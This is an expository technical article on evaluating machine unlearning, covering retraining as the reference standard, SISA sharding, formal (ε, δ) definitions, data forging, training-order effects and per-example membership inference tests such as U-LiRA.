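# Retraining without the forget set as the reference standard for evaluating machine unlearning

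## What retraining without the forget set provides

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a model trained on them. Often the need arises when someone who gave a company photographs or medical records withdraws permission, and laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give that person a right to erasure. Deleting the files is easy, but removing their influence from the model is harder because it may have memorised part of them. Developers also request unlearning when they find that some examples were mislabelled or planted by an attacker.

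Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe a typical case that they set as a public competition. A company trains a model to estimate people's ages from face photographs, and some of those people later ask for their data to be deleted. The model trained on all the photographs is the original model. The photographs to be deleted form the forget set, and the rest of the training data form the retain set. Applying the original recipe (the same architecture, optimiser and settings) to the retain set alone produces a retrained model, which some papers call the oracle. A smaller example with simpler arithmetic is an image classifier trained on 50,000 labelled photographs, 100 of which must be deleted.

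The request amounts to a counterfactual question: what would this classifier be like if it had never seen those 100 photographs? Nobody can read the answer off its weights, because training adjusts them a little after each small batch of images, and each adjustment starts from the result of the earlier ones. A photograph in the first batch therefore has some effect on every later step. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave this as one reason unlearning is hard, and five years later Triantafillou and colleagues still listed tracing such influence accurately and efficiently as an open problem.

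If the developer removes the 100 photographs and retrains from random weights, the photographs cannot affect the new model, however far their influence had spread in the original. Bourtoule and colleagues say that this gives the data's owner a certificate of removal. The certificate rests on how the model was trained and cannot be verified from the weights alone, because training on the same data can produce different weights, and two different datasets can lead to the same ones.

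Retraining a large model for every deletion request would be too expensive. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Retraining took 43 minutes, while the paper's own unlearning method took under 3. Most people could accept a 43-minute wait, but *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimated training cost of over $100 million for GPT-4, and deletion requests keep arriving. Researchers have therefore looked for approximate unlearning methods, which edit the original model. One simple method continues training on the retain set and relies on the influence of the forget set fading. Another runs training in reverse on the forget set to increase the model's error on those examples. The competition allowed such methods roughly 20% of the time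 that retraining takes.

### A remedy, a definition and a measuring standard

Papers on unlearning bring in retraining for three purposes, and its cost matters differently for each.

An operator can use retraining as a remedy by deleting the data, training a new model and deploying it. One training run is enough for each request or batch of requests, and nobody has to test whether the new model forgot anything. The operator has to repeat the run for later requests, but retraining may still be the right choice. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) notes that all current shortcuts may prove inadequate for some forget sets, in which case one should retrain despite the computation required.

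Retraining without the forget set can define successful unlearning without anyone having to retrain a model. Under this definition, a procedure succeeds if it produces the models that retraining would have produced. Unlearning is exact if the procedure's output has the same distribution as retrained models. Approximate methods aim to come close to that distribution, and formal definitions specify how close they must be.

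Researchers use retraining as a measuring standard by choosing a model small enough to retrain, retraining it without the forget set, and checking how closely the unlearned model matches it. Fan and colleagues average the gaps between the unlearned and retrained models on four measures: accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and test images, and the result of a privacy test. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) subtract each of the three accuracy gaps from 1 and multiply the results to get a score. Gaps of 5, 0 and 2 percentage points give 0.95 × 1 × 0.98, or about 0.93, and a perfect match gives 1. Experimenters may need many retrained models, whereas an operator needs only one.

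Researchers can use a retrained model as a reference without defining unlearning as matching it. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares each unlearned model with a model trained only on the retain set, but states that this reference is not a gold-standard oracle. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) use a group of retrained models as their reference, but decline to make it an axiom for every kind of unlearning. One argument for this caution is that someone who wants an image generator to stop producing nudity cares about the images it produces, and may not mind whether a retrained generator would have behaved the same way.

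### Retraining only part of a system

Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated (SISA) training, a scheme named by Bourtoule and colleagues, falls between full retraining and editing the original model. The developer has to prepare for deletion before the first training run by splitting the data into shards and training one sub-model on each, with no exchange between them. To classify a photograph, the system runs every sub-model and, in the simplest version, takes a majority vote. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard held the example. To save more time, the developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training in stages, and stores the weights before each new stage. Retraining can then resume from the last weights stored before the deleted example was added.

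With 20 shards, the 50,000 photographs are split into groups of 2,500, and removing one photograph means retraining one sub-model on the 2,499 left in its group. Removing 100 photographs chosen at random means retraining nearly every sub-model, because the chance that a given shard contains none of them is about 0.6%. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise observed that sharding saved time only while the number of requests stayed below about three times the number of shards, though slicing continued to help.

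Their measured speed-ups varied a good deal with the task. Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, they handled 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on images of house numbers 2.45 times as fast, losing less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and top-five accuracy (how often the right class was among the top five guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained network reduced that loss to about 2 points.

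Using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but increases the number of models to train and maintain. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), this trade-off limits where the method can be used as models and datasets grow. For large language models, methods of this kind mostly address the further training of a base model rather than its pretraining, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025).

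SISA is an exact unlearning method under the definition of Bourtoule and colleagues, which requires that training on an example and then unlearning it yield the same distribution of models as training with the same mechanism without the example. SISA's mechanism is sharded training, so the right reference is another SISA system whose shards never held the forget set, not a single network trained on the retain set. An evaluator who used the single network could find a gap of many points on a task like ImageNet and blame it on leftover influence, even though none remains. The gap comes from sharding and existed before any deletion.

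### Why the reference is a distribution

Training twice on the same 49,900 photographs normally gives two different models. Summers and Dinneen (2021) describe the causes in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. The weights start at random values, and the program shuffles the images into new batches on every pass. It also alters the images at random, for instance by flipping some of them left to right (augmentation), and some recipes switch off random parts of the network during training. Finally, fast numerical libraries do not always return exactly the same result for the same operation.

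A training seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, controls most of the randomness in training. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), fixing the seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation made repeated runs produce the same network. Hardware can still make runs differ. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with all such choices fixed matched exactly on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors their weights diverged within 100 training steps.

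Retraining with the original model's seed and changing only the data produces one of many possible retrained models, and there is no more reason to treat that model than any other as what the classifier "would have been". Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou give their retrained models the original's initial weights, but deleting data still changes the training run. With 100 photographs removed, the batches no longer hold the same images, and very small differences grow during training. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single initial weight by the smallest step the computer's number format allows, the finished models varied nearly as much as when every source of randomness was free to vary.

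The answer to the counterfactual question is therefore a distribution of models, called the reference distribution, and each retraining run draws one model from it. Unlearned models also form a distribution, which depends on the original model's training seed and on the unlearning seed, which fixes the random choices made during the edit. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, warn that varying only the unlearning seed generally cannot make up for keeping the training seed fixed. Triantafillou and colleagues accordingly describe measuring unlearning as estimating how close two distributions are.

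### The target for forget accuracy

An unlearned model should do about as well on the forget set as a model retrained without it. A classifier retrained without the 100 photographs has still learned from the 49,900 others what trucks and frogs look like, so it will recognise most of the trucks and frogs among the 100. Suppose it labels about 85 of the 100 correctly, 84 in one run and 87 in the next. The target for an unlearned classifier is then about 85, not zero. If it still gets all 100 right, it has probably kept some information about them. Getting all 100 wrong is not a sign of more thorough forgetting, because missing exactly those images also takes information about them, and an outsider who noticed the pattern could tell which photographs somebody had asked to remove.

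In published results too, retrained models are about as accurate on a random forget set as on test images, because they saw neither in training. After Fan and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the retrained models labelled 94.8% of the forget set and 94.3% of the test images correctly. In *FaLW* (2026), the corresponding figures were 64.8% and 64.2% on CIFAR-100, which is harder and has a hundred classes. The right target therefore depends on the dataset, and a target of 95% would be about 30 points too high for CIFAR-100.

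A retrained model's accuracy on the forget set also changes when the forget set is not random. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou report retrained models with 94.1% accuracy on one CIFAR-10 forget set and 89.2% on another, while accuracy on test images stayed near 93.7%. The difference depends on how far the model had to memorise the examples. The usual memorisation score of an example is the probability that a model predicts its given label after training with it, minus the same probability after training without it. A clear photograph of a truck might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, and Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues point out that the original model already behaves much like a retrained one on such images. A truck mislabelled as a frog might score 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. A model would almost never answer "frog" unless it had been trained on that example, so retraining without such examples brings accuracy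 on them, measured against the wrong label, close to zero.

Zero is also the right score on the forget set when that set is an entire class. The retrained models of Yong and colleagues scored 0% on the removed class because nothing in their training data carried that label. The target is still the retrained model's score, which in this case is zero.

Choosing the wrong target can change which method ranks first. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou tried three approximate methods on the forget set where retrained models reached 89.2%, and these left forget accuracies of 83.3%, 87.9% and 93.1%. If lower is better, the method at 83.3% ranks first. Measured by distance from the retrained models, it ranks last and the method at 87.9% ranks first. Each figure averages only three runs, so the exact order is somewhat uncertain. Pushing forget accuracy down too aggressively can also lower accuracy on the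 retain set, as Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) warn in *Learning with Unlearning*.

### Guessing membership from a model's outputs

Accuracy measures only whether a model's answers are right. A model may label a forgotten photograph correctly, as a retrained model would, but with suspiciously high confidence. Membership inference tests use such traces to predict whether a given example was in a model's training data. To learn what the traces look like, an evaluator can train shadow models, which are models of the same kind trained on data the evaluator chose.

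Two rates describe how well such a test works. The true positive rate is the share of training examples that it flags as training examples, and the false positive rate is the share of unseen examples that it flags. A test that flags 60 of 100 training images and 10 of 100 unseen ones has rates of 60% and 10%. Loosening its threshold raises both. To sum up all thresholds in one number, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate and take the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen training example higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

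In unlearning, the forget set was in the training data and the edit then tried to undo that, so the test has to tell unlearned examples from examples the model never saw. Hayes and colleagues observe that if unlearned and retrained models had the same distribution, even the best possible test could only guess. But a test that does no better than guessing doesn't prove that the distributions match, because the test may be poor. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou use one of the simpler designs. They train a small classifier to separate retain-set images from test images by the size of the model's error on each, run it on the forget set, and record the share it classifies as unseen. As with accuracy, the score depends on how close this share is to the share the same kind of test gives for the retrained model, not on how extreme it is.

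## Formal definitions of a match with retraining, and their limits

Retraining on the same data can produce different models because training is random, so a definition of unlearning has to specify what it means for two random procedures to give the same result. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) proposed the first definition that works for randomised training. It compares the probabilities of the models that unlearning and retraining can produce.

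Exact unlearning requires that, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ R] = Pr[retrained model ∈ R].

Here Pr means probability and ∈ means "belongs to". Suppose, for example, that R is the set of all classifiers that mistake one particular truck for a frog. If 3% of retrained classifiers make that mistake, 3% of unlearned ones must make it too. The percentages must also match for every other set of classifiers, but no unlearned model has to equal any particular retrained model.

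Retraining satisfies this definition trivially, so the challenge for Ginart and colleagues was to satisfy it with less computation than retraining. They managed this for k-means, which sorts data points into groups around k centres. Their version rounds each centre to a point on a grid. Removing one record from thousands usually shifts a centre too little to change its rounded value. The procedure checks for such a change, and retrains from scratch only if it finds one or if the deleted record was one of the starting centres. Most deletions therefore leave the centres unchanged even though the unlearning is exact, so an unchanged model is not, on its own, evidence that unlearning failed.

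The basic definition also assumes that people choose what to delete without looking at the model. Ginart and colleagues add a robust version for an adversary who chooses deletions after looking at it. Their second k-means method assigns records to subgroups at random. An adversary who always deletes from the first subgroup makes it smaller than random assignment would, so the resulting model no longer has the distribution that retraining would give. Ordinary requests could also depend on the model, for instance if people ask for deletion because the model revealed something about them.

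### Allowing a small mismatch

Exact equality is too strict for most methods that edit a neural network. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, use a looser standard from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's record. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if both of these inequalities hold for every set R:

Pr[retrained ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned ∈ R] + δ

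Pr[unlearned ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained ∈ R] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, neither probability can be more than e^0.1, or about 1.105, times the other. If 3% of retrained classifiers mistake the truck for a frog, then between about 2.7% and 3.3% of unlearned ones must do the same.

The number δ (delta) allows for rare failures. Suppose an unlearning program retrains properly 999 times in 1,000, but the other time returns a model that retraining could never produce. If δ = 0, the program fails the definition at every finite ε, because the ratio of that model's probability under unlearning to its probability under retraining is infinite. With δ = 0.001, the program meets the definition even at ε = 0. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning.

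Both inequalities are necessary. An earlier approximate definition by Ginart and colleagues had only one, which limited how much more likely unlearning could be than retraining to produce any given kind of model. Under that definition, retraining could still produce some models that unlearning never would, and anyone who saw such a model would know that the developer had retrained.

Definitions also differ in how many cases they cover. Neel and colleagues require the inequalities to hold for every dataset and every sequence of additions and deletions, so their ε also applies to future requests. Triantafillou and colleagues define ε for one fixed dataset and forget set, because their competition tested that case. Under their definition, ε may be small for 100 clear photographs of trucks and much larger for 100 mislabelled ones.

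### Telling unlearned models from retrained ones

The two inequalities limit how well any test can distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones. Suppose a tester receives a model and applies some rule to decide which kind it is. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of retrained models that the rule labels "unlearned", and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of unlearned models that it labels "retrained". The section above used error rates for tests on single examples, but here they apply to whole models.

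Let R be the set of models that the rule labels "unlearned". An unlearned model falls in R with probability 1 − FNR, and a retrained one with probability FPR. Putting these into the second inequality gives 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ. Applying the first inequality to all the models outside R gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε·FNR + δ. Rearranged, these become

FPR + e^ε·FNR ≥ 1 − δ

FNR + e^ε·FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the same short derivation for privacy. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that the converse also holds, so limits of this kind on every possible rule are equivalent to the original definition. Triantafillou and colleagues applied the result to unlearning. It holds however much computing power the tester has.

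If a rule makes each kind of error 10% of the time and δ = 0, then 0.1 + 0.1·e^ε must be at least 1. So e^ε is at least 9 and ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2, which means a claim that the method achieves ε = 1 would be false.

A rule that is wrong more often overall can still give stronger evidence against a method. Suppose a rule misses half of the unlearned models but mislabels only 1% of the retrained ones. The second inequality becomes 0.5 + 0.01·e^ε ≥ 1, so ε is at least log 50, or about 3.9. This rule's average error rate is 25.5%, compared with 10% for the other rule, but it is very rarely wrong when it labels a model "unlearned".

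By the same formula, if a rule makes both errors equally often and δ = 0, its error rate is at least 1/(1 + e^ε). This minimum is 47.5% at ε = 0.1, which is close to guessing, and 27% at ε = 1. At ε = 5 it is 0.7%, which leaves very little protection. A rule's error rates give only a lower bound on ε, since a better rule might raise it, and in experiments the rates are estimated from a limited number of models.

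The formal definitions cover only a tester who sees one model. Someone who kept a copy of the original can compare it with the unlearned model, and the difference may reveal whose data the developer removed. Neel and colleagues point out that standard deletion guarantees, including exact unlearning, don't protect against this comparison. Even retraining without the data can therefore expose the person who asked for deletion.

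### Weights and outputs

A guarantee about weights carries over to anything computed from them. Suppose a tester sees only the probability that a classifier assigns to "truck" for one photograph, and wants to know how often it exceeds 0.9. The weights that produce a probability above 0.9 form a set. The two inequalities already hold for that set, so they hold for the output with the same ε and δ. The same is true for any number of photographs and any further calculation on the outputs, as long as the calculation uses no other information about the forget set.

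Matching outputs do not imply matching weights, because very different weights can give the same outputs. For example, a network could store a deleted photograph in the incoming weights of a unit that has no effect on the network's outputs. Those outputs could match those of retrained models exactly, yet anyone who downloaded the weights could recover the photograph.

Matching each output separately is weaker still. For example, retrained classifiers might always get exactly one of two difficult photographs right, with either equally likely, while unlearned classifiers get both right half the time and neither right the other half. Both groups are then right 50% of the time on each photograph, but a tester who checks a classifier's results on both photographs can always tell which group it belongs to.

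Evaluators mostly accept this limitation. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, note that people compare outputs because checking weights would mean comparing distributions with millions or billions of dimensions. Comparing outputs makes sense when outsiders can only query a model, but much less sense when the developer releases the weights.

Neel and colleagues draw a related distinction between two forms of unlearning. In their setup, the developer may keep a secret internal model and publish a version with random noise added to its weights. The weaker form requires only the published version to match, so the secret one may still carry some trace of the deleted data. The stronger form, which they call perfect, also requires a match in whatever the developer saves for the next request.

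### When one retrained model is enough

For some simple models, retraining has only one possible result because the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, is strongly convex. This means that it curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount m. Logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features, has such a loss once the developer adds a suitable penalty for large weights.

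A strongly convex loss has a single lowest point. Suppose two different settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, both reached the lowest loss. Strong convexity with constant m implies that the loss halfway between them is lower by at least (m/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between them. No loss can be lower than the lowest, so two such settings cannot exist. Training that reaches the minimum therefore ends at the same weights whatever the seed, so the reference distribution is a single point that one retraining run can find.

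Getting very near that point is not enough for a small ε, though. If retraining always sets some weight to 0.5000 and unlearning always sets it to 0.5001, anyone can tell the two apart by looking at the fourth decimal place. After each deletion, Neel and colleagues' procedure starts from the old weights, takes some gradient descent steps on the remaining data, and adds Gaussian noise to every weight before publication. A retrained model gets noise from the same distribution, which makes the small remaining difference hard to detect.

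The noise needed depends on how far apart the two models can be. Deleting one of n examples moves the minimum of the loss by at most 2L/(mn), where L limits how steeply the loss on any one example can change. With L = 1, m = 0.1 and n = 50,000, that is 0.0004. Each gradient step then multiplies the remaining distance by at most (M − m)/(M + m), where M is the most that the loss curves in any direction. If M = 1, this factor is about 0.82. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0012 after 10 steps per deletion and about 0.00014 after 20. Doubling the computation therefore cuts the noise roughly eightfold, which makes the model more accurate. An evaluator still needs only one retraining run, because that run gives the centre of the reference distribution and the developer knows how much noise surrounds it.

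A deep network's loss has many low regions instead of a single lowest point, so one retrained network is only one sample from the reference distribution. Its distance from an unlearned network includes both any remaining influence of the forget set and retraining noise, which is the variation among models trained on the same data with the same procedure.

Most unlearning methods with a proven (ε, δ) guarantee require a loss that is convex or has a unique minimum, and only a handful cover losses like those of neural networks, according to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026). In the paper's audits of trained models, two of that handful had very small lower bounds on ε, consistent with their guarantees. Methods without proofs, such as reversing training on the forget set or continuing it on the retain set, often had lower bounds above 50 or 60. At ε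 = 50, the definition allows a test to tell the unlearned model from a retrained one with only about two errors in 10²² tries, so it offers effectively no protection.

However, the audit gave the attacker the initial weights and the order of the training data, so little randomness remained to mask small differences unless the unlearning method added some. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a lack of added noise, and a bound of 50 doesn't measure how much data was remembered.

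### Choosing the reference

All these definitions compare the unlearned model with a reference, which is usually, but not necessarily, retraining by the original recipe. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a definition that requires only that the unlearned models resemble those produced by some reference algorithm using the retain set alone. Georgiev and colleagues go further, calling the choice of reference "somewhat arbitrary" and accepting any distribution that does not depend on the forget set and produces useful models. The reference could come from a different training algorithm or from ensembles of models. Their own experiments mostly use ordinary retraining.

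Without the usefulness requirement, a method could reduce the original model to random guessing and still match its reference perfectly, because a classifier that guesses at random makes no use of the 100 deleted photographs.

Even among useful references, the choice can change whether a method counts as a match. Suppose an unlearning method finishes with ten extra passes over the retain set, and these raise accuracy on test images by one point. That point is a mismatch with plain retraining, but the mismatch may disappear if the retrained model also gets the same ten passes. Neither reference has used the forget set, so both are legitimate, but a developer who picked one after seeing the results could make a method look better than it is. A value of ε means little unless the researchers reporting it name the reference, preferably before running the comparison.

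Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) argue in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* that measuring distance from retrained models is flawed because it cannot separate a failure to forget from harmless changes that the unlearning method introduces. They propose a relative test, which asks whether the unlearned models are closer to retrained models or to the original ones. A method can then pass despite a small, harmless change in accuracy. But a method that removed only slightly more than half of the forget set's influence could also pass, so the test is better at catching clear failures than at certifying that nothing remains.

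### The same weights from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can establish unlearning by examining a finished model. Each training step changes the weights by the average of the adjustments computed for a small batch of examples, and two different batches can produce nearly the same average. A dishonest developer could therefore edit the record of the original training run, replacing each batch that contains a deleted example with one that doesn't but produces almost the same step. This substitution, which the paper calls forging, leaves the weights unchanged but makes the record describe a run that did not use the deleted example.

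Two large batches from the same population tend to move the weights in almost the same way. If the adjustments for single examples have total variance σ² around their mean, the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this average lies at least a distance t from the mean is at most σ²/(b·t²). With σ² = 1 and t = 0.1, this bound is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 0.1% for batches of 100,000.

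From this they prove that forgeries exist for any error tolerance above zero, provided the developer can choose the batch size and keep collecting data. Specifically, almost every dataset is part of some larger dataset that can be forged from a completely separate one. They also tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen digit, they sampled many batches without it and kept the one that produced the closest step. With batches of 1,000, the forged step was usually within about 0.000001 of the real one. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the algorithm a developer runs, and that the developer has to provide evidence of having run it.

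The argument defeats any definition that counts a model as unlearned if training on the retain set could have produced its weights, since the untouched original might then pass. It is a weaker objection to equality in distribution. Even if retraining could produce the original's weights, this definition requires unlearning to produce them only as often as retraining would. Retraining would very rarely produce a classifier that is unusually confident about all 100 deleted photographs, so a method that returned such an original every time would fail the definition.

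Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply. They note that the developer could also change how often each batch comes up, so that forged runs produce the same distribution of weights as the original training. But that would no longer be ordinary retraining. The freedom to choose another reference doesn't help either, because the developer would work out the new batch frequencies from runs that used the deleted photographs. The reference would then depend on the forget set, which Georgiev and colleagues rule out.

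Later work has also questioned whether forging would fool a careful auditor. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing forging methods can never reproduce a step exactly. An auditor with the original hardware and software could therefore demand zero error. Without them, honest recomputation also produces small errors, so Suliman and colleagues measured those errors on several kinds of network. Forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, which makes current forgeries easy to detect. They suspect that finding an exact forgery made of valid images and labels may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that, under mild conditions on the data, a randomly sampled example has a vanishingly small chance of serving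 as a forgery, so a forger would almost certainly have to engineer one.

These replies make training records more trustworthy as evidence, but we still can't tell from the final weights whether a developer has unlearned the data. The k-means example supports the same conclusion without relying on dishonesty. A developer who ran the exact deletion procedure and one who ignored the request would usually have identical centres, even though only the first has unlearned anything. Thudi and colleagues therefore say that even a method with a proven guarantee needs a check that the developer used it.

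An outsider who cannot retrain also does not know the retrained models that the definition refers to. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions of this type generally not auditable for that reason. It replaces the retrained model with a statistical independence condition that an auditor can test, and proves that this condition, together with a requirement that the model stay useful, implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense.

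### When the order of training matters

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) question whether unlearning methods can match retraining when models learn in stages. Developers may, for example, train a language model first to follow instructions and later to refuse dangerous requests. Two models that learn the same data in different orders end up with different weights. Local unlearning methods compute their edits from the forget set alone, without information about the order of the stages. Yu and colleagues conclude that, in general, a single local method cannot bring both models to the same retrained model.

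The theorem covers linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Two models train on datasets A and B in opposite orders, with a penalty at each stage for moving the weights far from their values at the end of the previous stage. Unlearning then uses gradient ascent with a fixed step size to raise the squared error on the forget set. The theorem also assumes that the inputs come from continuous distributions, that no forget example is a linear combination of the others, and that there are at least as many test examples as forget examples.

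Under these assumptions, the two models' predictions eventually move apart exponentially. For example, with one weight and one forget example whose input is 1, each gradient ascent step of size 0.05 multiplies the difference between the models by 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.1. A difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. Once the models are far enough apart, they cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

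But the original recipe includes the order of the stages, so each model arguably has its own reference: a model retrained in the same order without the forget set. The theorem still holds in the long run, because the distance between the two references stays fixed while the unlearned models keep moving apart. However, gradient ascent that runs long enough will usually ruin even a single model, whatever its training history, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners stop early for this reason. The practical question is whether order matters within a few steps of gradient ascent.

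Yu and colleagues tested this on five language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on four datasets in sequence: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals, which were later the forget set, came first, second, third or last. They then applied gradient ascent and two gentler local methods, NPO and SimNPO, for one pass over the refusals.

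Training order strongly affected unlearning. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. The most recently learned refusals were the slowest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, and the two exceptions were the Qwen models under SimNPO. For the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by 20 percentage points or more between orders. Some pairs of models made nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged within a few steps.

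A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one wording of an answer also makes another wording unlikely. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned two wordings of the same unsafe answers, along with refusals, in six orders, and gradient ascent then targeted one of the wordings. That wording became unlikely in all six orders, and the other wording also became unlikely in two of them.

Yu and colleagues did not measure which of these models came closest to retraining, and say that this was not their aim. Their results are good evidence that local methods depend on training history, but weaker evidence about how far these methods end up from the right reference, since models retrained in different orders would also differ. The main experiment trained only one model for each order and base model, so any single gap includes some variation between training seeds. The slow unlearning of recent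 data is harder to explain by seed variation, because it appeared in all five models under both gradient ascent and NPO.

Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training, or come with certified guarantees. The procedure of Neel and colleagues shows why the first exclusion matters. It takes gradient steps on all the remaining data, and the loss on that data has a single minimum, so every model moves toward the same solution regardless of the order in which it was trained on the data. A local method, which doesn't use the retain set, has no such minimum to converge to, so finding the right stopping point would require the training history.

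## Experiments with per-example membership tests

Few unlearning methods for deep networks come with a proven guarantee, so researchers mostly test them by simulating attacks. Hayes and colleagues define the attack as a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger trains a classifier, picks a forget set from the training data and runs the unlearning method. A fair coin flip then determines whether the challenger gives the adversary a photograph from the forget set or one from the same population that the classifier was not trained on. The adversary also receives the unlearned classifier and has to guess which kind of photograph it was given.

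The adversary knows the training recipe, the unlearning method and the population the data came from, so it can practice by training any number of similar models and applying the unlearning method to them. Few real attackers would have such resources. Hayes and colleagues assume them because privacy is generally a worst-case property, and testing against a weak attacker can make a method look safer than it is. They don't let the adversary choose the training data, because they want to know how unlearning performs on datasets people would actually use.

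Blind guessing wins half the time, and after perfect unlearning no strategy could do better.

### One rule for every example

Most unlearning papers have used what Hayes and colleagues call a population test, which applies the same decision rule to all examples. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple one. A logistic regression learns to separate forget-set images from test images using part of the unlearned model's losses on them, and its accuracy on the remaining losses is the score. Both groups of images have to come from the same class. If the forget set held only cats and the test images covered every class, the regression could score well by separating cats from other things, without detecting membership.

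Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, a standard image network. The membership test was right 65% of the time on the original model, 54% on a retrained one, and 78% on one unlearned with SCRUB, the method their paper introduces. SCRUB trains the model to disagree with the original on the forget set while agreeing with it on the retain set. Here the disagreement went too far, and the error on the forgotten images was high enough to identify them. When the researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint, where the error on the forget set was closest to the error on unseen images of the same class, the test's accuracy fell to 59%.

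A logistic regression that takes a single loss value as input is just a threshold on that loss. It works well only if a given loss is equally strong evidence of membership for every photograph, but some photographs are much harder than others.

### One rule for each example

Per-example tests avoid this problem by asking what a particular photograph's output looks like with and without membership. The best known is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022 for ordinary privacy testing. Kurmanji and colleagues made the first adaptation to unlearning, and Hayes and colleagues followed with a version called U-LiRA. To test whether a classifier has forgotten one photograph of a truck, an evaluator goes through five steps:

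1. Train many shadow models on random samples of the data, some with the truck and some without.
2. Apply the unlearning method to remove the truck from the models that had it.
3. Record the probability p that each model gives to the correct label for this photograph, and convert it to a confidence, ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit one Gaussian (a bell curve) to the confidences of models that unlearned the truck, and another to those of models that never had it.
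5. Compute the same confidence for the classifier under test, and see which of the two curves is higher at that value.

The conversion in step 3, called logit scaling, turns a probability of 0.5 into 0, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. Raw probabilities would crowd together just below 1, where a bell curve fits badly. *WARP* (2025) points out that the shadow models in step 2 go through the same unlearning algorithm with the same hyperparameters as the model under test, which makes U-LiRA an attack tailored to each method.

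Suppose the confidences follow a Gaussian with variance 1, with mean 2 for models that have unlearned the truck and mean 0 for models that never trained on it. The classifier under test gives a confidence of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 82%. At 1.5, the first density is 0.352 and the second is 0.130, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.7. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the classifier unlearned this truck is 2.7/(2.7 + 1), or 73%.

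The two curves cross at 1. An attacker who guesses "unlearned" above that point is right 84% of the time. A more cautious attacker, willing to be wrong about only 1% of unseen photographs, would raise the cutoff to 2.33 and still catch 37% of the unlearned ones. Privacy researchers often prefer this second figure, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, because an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty can do harm even if its average accuracy is poor.

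U-LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a cutoff on that ratio catches at least as many of the unlearned cases as any other rule with the same false positive rate. But this guarantee requires the true distributions of whole models, while U-LiRA uses one output per model and two fitted curves. It may therefore miss traces that a better attack would find.

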